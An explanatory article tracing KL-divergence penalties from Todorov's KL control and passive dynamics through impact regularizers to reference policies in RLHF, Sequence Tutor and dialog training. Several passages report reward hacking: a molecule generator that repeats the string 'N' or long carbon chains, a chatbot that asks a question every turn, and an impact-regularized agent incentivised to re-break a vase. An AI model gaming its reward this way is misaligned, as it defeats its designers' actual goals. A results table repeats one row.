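# Passive Dynamics, Reference Policies and the KL Penalty for Departing from a Default

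## What is a default behaviour, and how can departing from it be priced?

A default behaviour is what a system does when nothing is done to change it. A rocket with its engines off falls, and a language model that has had only its first training continues text in the manner of the documents it learned from. Designers usually want to improve on the default without abandoning it altogether. One way to do this is to reward the system for good results and subtract a penalty based on how far its behaviour has moved from the default. KL control, a branch of optimal control theory from the 2000s, includes such a penalty in its equations. Developers of language models have since used a penalty of the same form, with an earlier version of the model as the default. The initials stand for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, the mathematicians who introduced the underlying measure in 1951.

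### The vocabulary of control and training

Control theorists and machine-learning researchers use much the same terms to describe behaviour. A state is the situation a system is in, an action is something it can do there, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reward is a number that scores what happens. Control theorists tend to minimize cost, which is reward with the sign reversed, while machine-learning researchers tend to maximize reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the actions are turning the heater on and off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

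The thermostat doesn't control how fast the room warms. Transition probabilities describe this by giving the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning searches for a high-reward policy by trial and error.

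Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. Developers first pretrain the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Lambert notes that when asked for the capital of France, it may reply with the same question about Germany and Italy, because it is continuing a list. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on examples of instructions and suitable responses.

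Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of which response is better. A separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The prompt serves as the state and the whole response as a single action. Developers commonly subtract from the score a multiple of the language model's KL divergence from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy. This is most often the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include this penalty.

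### Measuring the departure

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. With p for the default and π for the new policy, the definition is

KL(π||p) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. For each outcome, the logarithm records how much more or less likely the new policy has made it. The sum averages those logarithms, weighting each outcome by how often the new policy produces it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

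*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can keep a reinforcement learner safe, and explains the divergence as expected evidence. Suppose an observer sees a run of actions without knowing whether they came from the new policy π or the default p. If they came from π, KL(π||p) is the average weight of evidence the observer gains for π over p. The penalty is therefore large for a departure the observer would soon detect and small for one that would go unnoticed for a long time. The divergence for a whole sequence of actions is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

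The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a true distance, though people often call it one. If the default is a fair coin and the new policy uses a lopsided coin that lands heads once in a hundred tosses, the divergence is 0.64 nats. If the roles are swapped, it is 1.61 nats. If the lopsided coin lands heads only once in a million tosses, moving from that default to a fair coin gives a divergence of 6.2 nats, and this grows without bound as heads gets rarer. The divergence in the other direction never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, even if the new coin always lands tails.

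The KL penalty is therefore fairly small when a policy specializes by giving up something the default often does, but it can be very large when the policy branches out into something the default hardly ever does. A reader gives an example in the discussion of the online essay *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence*. The divergence is low if the default has two peaks and the new distribution sits on one of them, but high if the default has one peak and the new distribution has two.

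If the default never produces a certain outcome, the ratio π(x)/p(x) has a zero denominator there, and the divergence is infinite even if the new policy produces that outcome only once in a billion tries. Cohen and colleagues use a coin that never lands heads to show that two policies can be infinitely far apart while differing arbitrarily little in what they usually do. A policy at finite divergence must therefore stay within the default's support, the set of outcomes to which the default gives more than zero probability.

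This feature makes the measure attractive for safety. Cohen and colleagues argue that, with a small enough divergence, very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the default stay very unlikely. But a small divergence still allows large relative increases. If the default takes some action once in a million times, raising the rate a thousandfold, to once in a thousand, adds only about 0.006 nats to the divergence. Whether that is tolerable depends on the action. The penalty rules out an action completely only if the default gives it a probability of exactly zero, which neural language models seldom do.

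### A coin toss, worked through

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, introduces the priced version of control with a single toss. Left alone, the coin is fair. In KL control this uncontrolled behaviour has the name passive dynamics: the transition probabilities of a system when no control is applied. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The controller may bias the coin as much as it likes, but it pays the KL divergence between the biased coin and the fair one. If h is the chosen probability of heads, the expected total cost is

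C(h) = h + h log(2h) + (1 − h) log(2(1 − h)).

The first term is the expected cost of heads, and the other two add up to the divergence. The slope is zero at the minimum, so 1 + log(h/(1 − h)) = 0 and h = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

| Probability of heads | Expected cost of heads | KL cost (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (coin left alone) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
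| 0.27 (optimum) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0 (heads removed) | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At first, shifting the coin away from its default lowers the expected cost by more than it adds in KL penalty. Moving the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.40 saves 0.10 in expected cost and adds 0.02 nats. Beyond the optimum at 0.27, the penalty outweighs the saving. Going from 0.27 to zero saves another 0.27 but adds 0.58 nats. A controller that eliminated heads would have a higher total cost than one that left the coin alone.

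Raising the cost of heads never makes it worthwhile to eliminate heads completely, because the slope of the KL cost becomes infinitely steep as h approaches zero. When heads costs 1, cutting its probability from 0.01 to zero saves 0.01 but adds nearly six times that to the KL cost. If heads costs c instead, the best probability is 1/(1 + eᶜ), which is small for large c but never zero. At a cost of 10, heads still comes up about once in 22,000 tosses.

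Todorov's earlier paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* treats the KL cost as a set of payments, which makes it easier to see why the optimal probability of heads is 0.27. Before each transition, the controller sets a price of log(π/p) for every possible outcome, and afterwards it pays the price of the outcome that occurred. If the price is negative, the controller receives that amount instead. With the coin at its optimal bias, the controller pays 0.38 for tails and receives 0.62 for heads. Heads also has its own cost of 1, so the total is 0.38 for either outcome, and shifting more probability from one to the other gains nothing. The average payment is the 0.11 nats in the table. This is a small departure from the fair coin, since an observer who began undecided between the fair coin and the biased one would need about 27 tosses, on average, for the evidence to reach odds of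 20 to 1.

### What can stand as the default

For the coin, and for many engineering problems, the default is what the system does under physics alone. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, give the example of a rocket in a gravitational field, whose thrusters burn fuel to change its path. The path under gravity alone is the default because departing from it takes effort, whether or not it leads where the rocket should go.

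Piray and Daw, who are neuroscientists, study a default inside the brain. They reuse Todorov's calculation for a choice between two options, where the better one ends up with probability 0.73, and propose that people plan by making adjustments around a default policy. The default in such a model can also be past behaviour. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* (Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to an experiment in which people followed a marked route through a virtual maze five times and then had to find their way between landmarks. Repeating the practised route carried no penalty, and every other path carried a penalty measured in control information. The penalty for walking the practised route backwards was high, although every corridor on it was familiar, because the penalty applies to the choice at each point and a person going backwards makes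 the opposite choice at each one.

A default can also be an imitation of people. A pretrained language model predicts what human writers would put next, so a penalty for departing from it is indirectly a penalty for departing from human writing habits. Similarly, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) describes driving agents trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from a model of human drivers. That model matched the recorded human actions 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

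In the driving objective as written, however, the human model comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is large when an agent never does something that people often do. If one time in ten the agent uses a manoeuvre that no human driver uses, the penalty could be as small as 0.1 nats, whereas the order usual in RLHF would make it infinite. Two systems can therefore both have "a KL penalty towards human behaviour" and discourage quite different things.

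Imitation also requires choosing whom to imitate. Cohen and colleagues speak of a trusted policy, by which they mean only that the demonstrators reliably avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, even if they are not wise or good in general. A policy learned by imitating these demonstrators only approximates their behaviour.

Doing nothing seems the safest default, and it is the usual starting point for impact regularizers, which penalize an agent for changing its surroundings. Most of these compare states of the world instead of probabilities of actions, so the penalty is generally not a KL divergence, but the designer still has to choose what to compare the agent's effects with. One candidate is the world as it was when the agent started, but this differs from the world in which the agent does nothing, because some things change without the agent. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility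 Preservation* (2019) points out that comparing with the starting state would penalize the movement of a clock's hands.

Comparing the world with what it would have been had the agent never acted avoids penalizing the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers an agent whose task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Without the agent the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The agent can therefore do best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. A stepwise version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removes this incentive.

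Even then, inaction may be a poor default. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, accept that inaction suits a cleaning robot, which can just stop. But a system driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing.

The formula for KL divergence does not depend on whether the default is good. Piray and Daw use the pull of a default policy to explain habits and slips of action, in which people keep doing what no longer serves them. Cohen and colleagues call constraining an agent to a familiar policy a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophe, then set out how it can fail. The mathematics is the same in both cases. In Todorov's example, the default does harm half the time, and the KL penalty for leaving it keeps more than half of that harm in place. If the default were a coin that never lands heads, no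 finite reward for heads could make it do so. For a trained system, it matters whether staying close to the default preserves safety or only resists change.

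## Why did KL control charge for departures from the uncontrolled system?

Todorov introduced the KL penalty in 2006 because it made a hard calculation easy. The penalty also had a physical meaning in mechanical systems, where it equals a measure of effort that engineers already used. Neither reason requires the uncontrolled system to be safe. The 2009 paper gives the example of a machine that wears out unless someone repairs it, so the controller's only task is to counteract the default.

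### The search behind every decision

A controller that looks only one step ahead will often choose badly, but it cannot list every possible future either, because their number grows exponentially with time. Control theorists get round this with the cost-to-go, v(x), which is the total cost a controller should expect from state x onwards if it acts as well as possible. Once v is known for every state, a good action is one that keeps the immediate cost plus the expected v of the next state as low as possible. The Bellman equation expresses this:

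v(x) = min over actions of [ immediate cost + expected v(next state) ].

The unknown v appears on both sides of the equation, and on one side it is inside a minimization over actions. The usual methods start with a guess for v, search through the actions in every state, correct the guess and repeat.

Todorov removed the search by changing what counts as an action. In an ordinary problem, the controller picks from a list of actions, such as "go left" and "go right", and each action determines the transition probabilities. In KL control, the controller chooses the transition probabilities directly, written u(x'|x) for a move from state x to state x'. Probabilities vary continuously, so Todorov could use calculus to find the best ones.

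This freedom makes the problem trivial unless it costs something. As Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, point out, a controller with a free choice of probabilities would move straight to the cheapest state with certainty. They add the KL cost "to get an interesting problem". The full immediate cost is

q(x) + KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) ),

where p is the passive dynamics and q is a state cost, which can be any function the designer likes. The KL term has no adjustable coefficient. A designer who wants departures to matter less can multiply all the state costs by the same factor, which has the same effect on behaviour as lowering the price of a nat.

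### From the cost to a linear equation

With this cost, the Bellman equation becomes

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of [ KL(u||p) + Σ u(x'|x) v(x') ].

Todorov solves the minimization in a few lines. The first step is to define z(x) = exp(−v(x)), the "desirability" of a state, which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since v(x') = −log z(x'), the two terms in the bracket combine into one:

Σ u(x'|x) log( u(x'|x) / [ p(x'|x) z(x') ] ).

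This looks like a KL divergence between u and the product pz, except that pz does not sum to 1. Dividing pz by its sum, G(x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x'), makes it a proper distribution, and the bracket becomes

KL( u || pz/G ) − log G(x).

Only the first term depends on u, and it falls to its minimum of zero when u equals pz/G. The best choice is therefore

u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G(x).

The controller takes the default probability of each next state, multiplies it by that state's desirability and rescales. What remains of the Bellman equation is v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), and taking exponentials gives

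z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

The equations no longer contain a minimization. Each unknown z is only multiplied by a fixed number and added to others, so a computer can solve for them all as simultaneous linear equations. Policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, has to solve a system of about this size in every round.

A corridor with three places in a row shows the equation at work. One end is the goal, and every step that begins anywhere else costs 1. Left alone, a walker in the middle moves to the goal or to the far end with equal probability. A walker at the far end stays there or moves to the middle, again with equal probability. No cost remains at the goal, so z is 1 there, and the other two values satisfy

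z(middle) = e⁻¹ [ ½ + ½ z(far) ],

z(far) = e⁻¹ [ ½ z(middle) + ½ z(far) ].

The solution is z(middle) = 0.192 and z(far) = 0.043, which correspond to total costs of 1.65 and 3.14.

| Starting place | Walker left alone | Always steps towards the goal | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4.00 | 1.69 | 1.65 |
| Far end | 6.00 | 3.39 | 3.14 |

At the optimum, the walker goes from the middle to the goal with probability 0.96 and from the far end to the middle with probability 0.82. Eliminating the last few wasted steps would add more in KL penalty than it saved, as with heads in the coin toss.

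The linear equation also makes the passive dynamics a convenient baseline. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly shows that z(x) is the average, over uncontrolled paths starting at x, of exp(−total state cost). A programmer can therefore estimate the best way to control a system by watching it run uncontrolled. Todorov used this fact to build a learning algorithm called Z-learning, and compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that has to learn a value for every combination of state and action. Z-learning reached accurate costs sooner in a simulated grid world.

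The same structure links control to statistical inference. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, Todorov (2008) shows that the equation for z matches the one statisticians use to calculate how well a hidden state explains later measurements. The passive dynamics correspond to the prior, which is what we expect before seeing any data, and exp(−q) corresponds to the evidence. Estimation algorithms can therefore solve control problems, provided the cost of control is a KL divergence from the passive dynamics.

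### Paying the chain to do otherwise

The solution also determines the payments described earlier for the coin. Todorov writes that the chain of states "likes to behave according to P", the table of passive probabilities, and that a controller can pay it to do something else. The liking is a figure of speech, but the payments can be calculated exactly. The best payment for each next state is a benchmark, −log G(x), minus that state's cost-to-go.

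In the corridor, with the walker in the middle, the benchmark is 0.65. The goal has no remaining cost, so the penalty is 0.65 if the walker gets there. The far end has a remaining cost of 3.14, so the penalty is −2.49 if the walker goes that way. As with the coin, the penalty and the remaining cost add up to the benchmark in both cases. Todorov calls this a high-level controller because it makes good states more likely without specifying a route, and the uncontrolled dynamics determine the details of the path.

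The controller incurs no KL cost where the default already does as well as any alternative. Todorov illustrates this with a random walk on a small network. At one point in the network, every available move leads to the goal equally fast, so the best action is to leave the walk unchanged, and the cost-to-go is the length of the shortest path. At another point, one move is better than the rest, and favouring it incurs a KL cost of 0.6 nats. States with several good moves therefore have a lower cost than states with only one, which Todorov presents as a built-in preference for tolerating error.

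The formula for u* shows that the controller leaves the system alone exactly when all the reachable next states have the same cost-to-go, whether they are equally good or equally bad. If a boat is about to go over a waterfall and every possible next position is equally hopeless, the optimal KL cost is zero. A zero KL cost means that the controller has nothing to gain by intervening at that step, but it isn't evidence that the default leads to a good outcome.

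### Jumps that no payment can buy

In the 2006 version, the controller multiplies each passive probability by the exponential of a number, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The 2009 paper requires u(x'|x) to be zero wherever p(x'|x) is zero. Todorov gives two reasons. Without this rule, the KL divergence would be undefined, and the agent might jump directly to the goal or make other physically impossible moves. In the corridor, the rule stops the controller from sending a walker from the far end to the goal in one step.

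The zeros in p therefore exclude only transitions the system cannot make, so they don't prevent moves that are possible but harmful. If the uncontrolled system has a one in a thousand chance of entering a dangerous state, a controller can make that transition certain for a KL penalty of log(1000), or 6.9 nats. For a one-in-a-million transition, the penalty is 13.8 nats. The penalty for a single step can never exceed log(1/p) for the least likely move available, so a large enough difference in state costs will always outweigh it.

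Todorov used this ceiling in one of the first applications, finding shortest paths through a network, with the passive dynamics set to a random walk along its links. The KL cost doesn't measure path length, so Todorov set the state cost of each step high enough to far outweigh it. The test network was a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. At a state cost of 40 per step, dividing each cost-to-go by 40 and rounding down gave the correct shortest path from every node. The method was about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard approach of working backwards from the destination.

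In this application the KL cost served to make the equations linear, and a large state cost then removed nearly all of its influence on the answer. The random walk did not describe a physical default either, since internet traffic does not move between routers at random by default. Todorov remarks that the idea of passive dynamics was common for continuous systems but rare for discrete ones, where the baseline would usually be a random walk. Neither the 2006 paper nor the 2009 paper gives safety as a reason for choosing it.

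### Where the charge measures effort

The physical justification comes from systems that move continuously under forces and noise. In one dimension, Todorov's model is

dx = a(x) dt + b ( u dt + σ dω ).

Here a(x) is the drift of the system when nobody pushes it, u is now a push instead of a set of probabilities, σ is the size of the random disturbances dω, and b is how strongly pushes and disturbances move the state. After a short time h, the uncontrolled system's position follows a bell curve with variance hσ²b². A push moves the centre of that curve by hbu without changing its width.

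The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. In this case,

KL = (hbu)² / (2hσ²b²) = (h/2σ²) u².

With several controls, the result is (h/2σ²)‖u‖², so doubling u quadruples the cost. Control engineers had long used this quadratic energy cost and could have derived it without KL divergence.

In one of Todorov's test problems, a car had to park on a hillside. Gravity, friction and random disturbances moved the car, and the control u was an acceleration along the road. The penalty was 5 per unit of time, plus u²/2 per unit of time for using the control, so the controller had to balance speed against energy. The passive dynamics were the car's motion when coasting, so penalizing departures from them meant penalizing use of the engine. Todorov's method found a good controller about ten times faster than policy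 iteration.

However, the KL penalty matches energy only when the noise level is fixed, because the noise level appears in the penalty's denominator. With h = 0.05 and σ = 1, a push of 2 incurs a KL penalty of 0.1 nats. If σ falls to 0.1, the same push uses no more fuel, but its penalty rises to 10 nats because it is much easier to distinguish from the noise. Todorov lists this coupling as a limitation. A more serious one is that noise and control must be able to cause the same movements, which rules out a boat whose motor drives it forwards while the wind blows it sideways.

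Work on the continuous case came first. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, turned a class of these problems into averages over random paths, with noise playing the role of temperature in physics. He also found that the best control can change qualitatively when the noise passes a critical level. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) still starts from the requirement that the noise be proportional to the inverse of the control cost.

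The physical interpretation has a problem when time is discrete but the state is continuous. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, point out that a push can move the centre of the bell curve but cannot change its width, so the controller cannot freely choose the transition probabilities. They show that a controller with that freedom would need to know each random disturbance before acting. The problem disappears over very short steps, because the optimal adjustment only shifts the curve. For longer steps, Ito and Kashima chose a new baseline on mathematical grounds, as Todorov had chosen his. They restore the linear equation by penalizing departures from a system that receives random inputs, where Todorov had used a system that receives none.

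### Two older baselines

The idea of comparing a process with an undisturbed version of itself is much older than KL control. In March 1931, Erwin Schrödinger presented a paper on diffusing particles to the Prussian Academy of Sciences. Suppose an observer records where many particles start, and later finds them in an arrangement that free diffusion would hardly ever produce. Schrödinger worked out which movements most probably led from the first arrangement to the second.

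In a small example, two boxes hold 100 particles each, and each particle has a 10 per cent chance of changing boxes. Normally about ten would cross in each direction. If the observer instead finds 150 particles in the right-hand box, the most probable explanation is that about 51 crossed to the right, five times the usual number, and only one crossed to the left.

Schrödinger's general solution multiplies the ordinary probability of each movement by one factor for the starting place and another for the finishing place. The optimal control law u* = pz/G has the same form, with 1/G as the starting factor and z as the finishing factor. If free diffusion would have produced the final arrangement anyway, the finishing factor is 1 everywhere and the particles diffuse freely.

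Schrödinger's problem has no controller and no control penalty. He was interested in the direction of time and in a resemblance to quantum mechanics. In *E. Schrödinger's 1931 paper "On the Reversal of the Laws of Nature"*, Chetrite, Muratore-Ginanneschi and Schwieger (2021) translate the paper into English and explain its link to control in a commentary. The chance that a large group of particles will move in some unusual way shrinks exponentially with the KL divergence from free diffusion, so the divergence here measures how surprising a movement is. The most probable movement is the one with the smallest divergence that still fits both observations, and finding it also solves an optimal control problem.

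A second line of work used KL divergence for control ten years before Todorov, but with a different kind of baseline. Miroslav Kárný's *Towards fully probabilistic control design* (1996) proposed a controller that brings the behaviour of the whole system as close as possible, in KL divergence, to a desired behaviour. The motive was again computational, since the standard approach took too much calculation to be widely usable. Kárný and Guy developed the method further in *Fully probabilistic control design* (2006).

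Kárný's baseline is an ideal, so a divergence of zero means that the controller has succeeded completely, whereas in Todorov's problems it means that the controller has done nothing. Kárný's formulation also needs no separate state cost, because the designer has already written the goal into the baseline.

Garrabé and Russo (2022) draw this distinction in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, a survey of both traditions. They describe an ideal baseline as one that expresses preferences about performance and safety, and a passive baseline as what the system does without control. They demonstrate the first kind on a one-kilogram pendulum that has to swing itself upright. The baseline came from recordings of a half-kilogram pendulum that could already do this. By staying close to the recorded behaviour, the heavier pendulum also swung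 up, and its controller needed to plan only two steps ahead. Staying close to the behaviour of a freely hanging pendulum would have kept it down.

### A machine that wears out

In Todorov's machine-repair problem, adapted from a textbook, the default is plainly bad. The machine's condition is a number from 1 to 100, where higher means more broken, and running the machine costs 0.02 times that number at each of 50 steps. If nobody repairs it, there is a 0.9 chance at each step that it stays the same or gets worse by up to eight points, with all nine outcomes equally likely, and a 0.1 chance that it improves by one to nine points. Its condition number rises by about three points a step on average, so a new machine left alone would be close to the worst state after a little over 30 steps.

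At each step, the operator can spend zero to nine units on repairs, at 0.1 per unit. Each unit shifts the probabilities one place towards better conditions. At nine units, the odds reverse and the machine has a 0.9 chance of improving.

Using the neglected machine as the baseline would have overpriced repairs. If the shifted probabilities wrap around within the eighteen conditions reachable in one step, the KL divergence from the neglected machine is 0.195 per unit of repair, almost twice the real price. A controller charged that much would have spent too little on maintenance.

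Todorov avoided this by solving for the passive dynamics, choosing a baseline p and a state cost q that together give each of the ten repair levels its true total cost. Under this baseline, a machine in the middle of the scale stays the same or gets worse about three times in four, compared with nine times in ten when it is neglected. Doing nothing therefore departs from the baseline and carries a KL charge, which a lower state cost cancels out. The baseline describes neither how the machine behaves when left alone nor how anyone would want it to behave.

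The fitted version's estimates of the cost-to-go had a squared correlation of 0.993 with the correct values. The repair policy that Todorov derived from that version performed 0.9 per cent worse than the best possible policy, while random repairs performed 64 per cent worse.

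## How did a trained model come to replace the uncontrolled system?

Todorov's equations require a default distribution, but it can come from any source. They worked even though his baseline for the repair problem didn't describe a real machine and the random walk over internet routers didn't describe real traffic. Over the next ten years, researchers tried replacing the uncontrolled system with the learner's own previous policy, uniform randomness, a policy shared between tasks and, finally, a neural network trained on human work. Todorov had penalized deviation to make the equations easier, whereas the researchers who trained networks on songs and conversations did so to preserve what those networks had already learned.

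### A default that follows the learner

In Todorov's problems, the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, objected that many real controllers cannot do this, a point Ito and Kashima also made later. Rawlik and colleagues instead used a default policy, π⁰, which gives the probability of each action in each state before costs are considered. The system's transition probabilities stay the same.

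Their derivation treats control as inference, as Todorov had in 2008. Imagine a light that comes on at each step with probability exp(−cost), so that cheap steps usually light it and expensive ones seldom do. Now suppose that it came on at every step. Bayes' rule, with π⁰ as the prior, shows which actions probably led to this. The KL divergence of any policy π from that answer is, apart from a constant,

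expected cost + KL(π||π⁰).

Minimizing this gives a compromise between low cost and closeness to π⁰. Rawlik and colleagues wanted the lowest cost, so they repeated the calculation with the new policy as the default. They proved that the expected cost never rises between rounds. Ψ-learning is their version of this method for a learner that has only sampled experience.

In Todorov's coin example, heads has a cost of 1 and the first default is a fair coin, so the first round lowers the probability of heads to 0.27. Further rounds change nothing if the fair coin remains the default, but if each round's result becomes the next default, the probability falls to 0.12 in the second round and 0.05 in the third. After ten rounds, heads is as rare as it would be after one round with a cost of 10 and a fair coin as the default. Ten rounds with an updated default therefore have the same effect as one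 round with the weight on the KL penalty cut to a tenth.

In Ψ-learning, the KL penalty affects how the policy changes during learning but has little influence on the final policy. Rawlik and colleagues conjectured that the policy converges on the best actions among those the original default policy could produce. If so, the only lasting restriction from that default is that it excludes actions outside its support.

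Many reinforcement learning methods restrain the learner in a similar way. The learner uses data from its recent policy to predict the effect of changing that policy, and these predictions become unreliable as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the recent one for the learner to rely on the predictions. Relative entropy policy search, from 2010, and trust region policy optimization, from 2015, both use KL divergence to limit how far one update can move the policy. The trust region moves with the policy after each update, so many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started. A penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy instead measures divergence from the same policy throughout training.

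### Uniform and shared defaults

Fox, Pakman and Tishby introduced G-learning in 2015, with a default that gives every action the same probability. It was meant to correct an error in Q-learning, which assumes that the learner will always take the action with the highest estimated value. When the estimates are noisy, the highest is often high only because of its error. If ten actions all have a true value of 0 and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. G-learning penalizes departures from the default, which keeps the learner from relying entirely on one estimate before it has enough evidence.

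A uniform default policy contains no knowledge to preserve. The KL divergence from it measures only how predictable the policy has become, so the penalty amounts to a reward for randomness, which researchers call an entropy bonus.

A default can also be learned during training. Distral, a method that Teh and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, trains a separate policy for each task and penalizes each one for diverging from a shared policy. The shared policy is trained at the same time to imitate the task policies, so it captures their common behavior. The penalty then transfers that behavior between tasks.

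Galashov and colleagues developed the idea in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) by hiding part of the situation from the default policy. A default without access to the goal's location may still learn to walk, because walking helps wherever the goal is. The penalty then discourages unusual ways of walking more than it discourages heading for a particular place. In both methods the default keeps changing as the learner improves, and nobody has to supply it in advance.

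### A melody model as the default

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) used a fixed default learned from human work. They first trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its own melodies wandered and often repeated the same note. Reinforcement learning could correct such faults because a rule against repetition is easy to write. But a short list of rules does not define a good melody, and training on the rules alone would erase everything else the network had learned from the songs.

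Earlier researchers had used trained networks as starting points for reinforcement learning, which was then free to overwrite them. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy and charged the learner for diverging from it. They wrote that they "treat a trained MLE sequence model as the prior policy", where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way of fitting a model to data. The objective was to maximize

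expected reward / c − KL(π||p),

where p is the frozen network. The constant c is the price in reward of one nat, which later papers call β.

The paper presents the method as an application of KL control and cites Todorov's original paper, a later one by Kappen and two co-workers, and a 2012 paper by Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar. It borrows Ψ-learning and G-learning by name, but replaces Ψ-learning's moving default and G-learning's uniform one with the frozen network.

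Generating melodies also fits Todorov's assumptions better than controlling most machines does. The state is the sequence of notes so far and the action is the next note, so choosing a note completely determines the next state. A controller that sets the probabilities of the notes therefore has the freedom over state transitions that Rawlik found missing elsewhere. The same is true of a language model choosing its next token.

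The reward came from a composition textbook and favoured melodies that stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), repeat short motifs and follow a large leap in the expected way. Jaques and colleagues compared three variants. The Ψ and G variants learn the objective above in two different ways. The Q variant adds the frozen network's log probability to the reward but leaves out the part of the KL penalty that encourages variety. The team generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

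| Measure | Frozen network | Q variant | Ψ variant | G variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Leaps followed in the expected way | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

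Repetition nearly disappeared, although the frozen network repeated notes often. The reward function subtracted 100 each time the learner repeated a note too often. Because c was 0.5, one such penalty offset 200 nats of divergence, enough to outweigh any tendency of the frozen network. The reward for having a single highest or lowest note was only 3, and those measures hardly improved.

The frozen network still influenced everything the rules left open. Without it, the learner's melodies ended up with an average probability of about 0.026 per note under the original network, which is what random choice among the 38 available actions would give. All three variants with the frozen network stayed above this level over three million training steps. Jaques and colleagues could have kept the melodies closer to the original network by raising c, but they thought the melodies sounded best with c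 at 0.5.

People on a crowdsourcing site also compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings. Listeners preferred all three variants to the frozen network, and preferred the Q and Ψ variants to the G variant.

The G variant's melodies were energetic and chaotic, with runs of repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues suggest that this happened because the G variant multiplies its learned preferences directly by the probabilities of the frozen default network, which strongly favours repetition. This can only be part of the explanation. The measured rate of excessive repeats was almost as low as in the other variants, so the runs must mostly have been short. The G and Ψ variants also have the same optimal policy in theory, so any difference between them arose in training, not from the penalty for departing from the default.

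In a second experiment, the network generated molecules, written as strings of characters. The share of strings that described valid molecules was 30.3 per cent for the frozen network and 35.8 per cent for the tuned model. Besides validity, the reward covered ease of synthesis and two measures of suitability as a drug. During development, the model learned to score well by producing the one-letter molecule N repeatedly, or a long chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for runs of carbon longer than any found there. These rules enforced a resemblance to real molecules that the frozen network had not guaranteed.

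Even with the extra penalties, the tuned model favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score on one of the drug measures fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The KL penalty did little to prevent this shortcut, partly because carbon is very common in the training data. A model can add more carbon without its molecules becoming very improbable under the default.

### Conversation without a chance to experiment

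Two years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. The default was now a model trained on existing conversations. They had a second reason for staying near it, because their learner trained on a fixed set of 14,232 recorded exchanges and could not try out new replies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner that overrates an unusual reply soon tries it, and the result corrects the error. With a fixed set of recordings, the error persists and the learner drifts towards replies it has no data on. The penalty keeps it among sentences that people could plausibly say.

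The chatbot earned rewards for signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and the number of times the person typed "ha". It also earned a reward for asking questions. A version without the KL penalty asked a question on every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing questions such as "where did you say to me?" The versions with the penalty became polite and cheerful.

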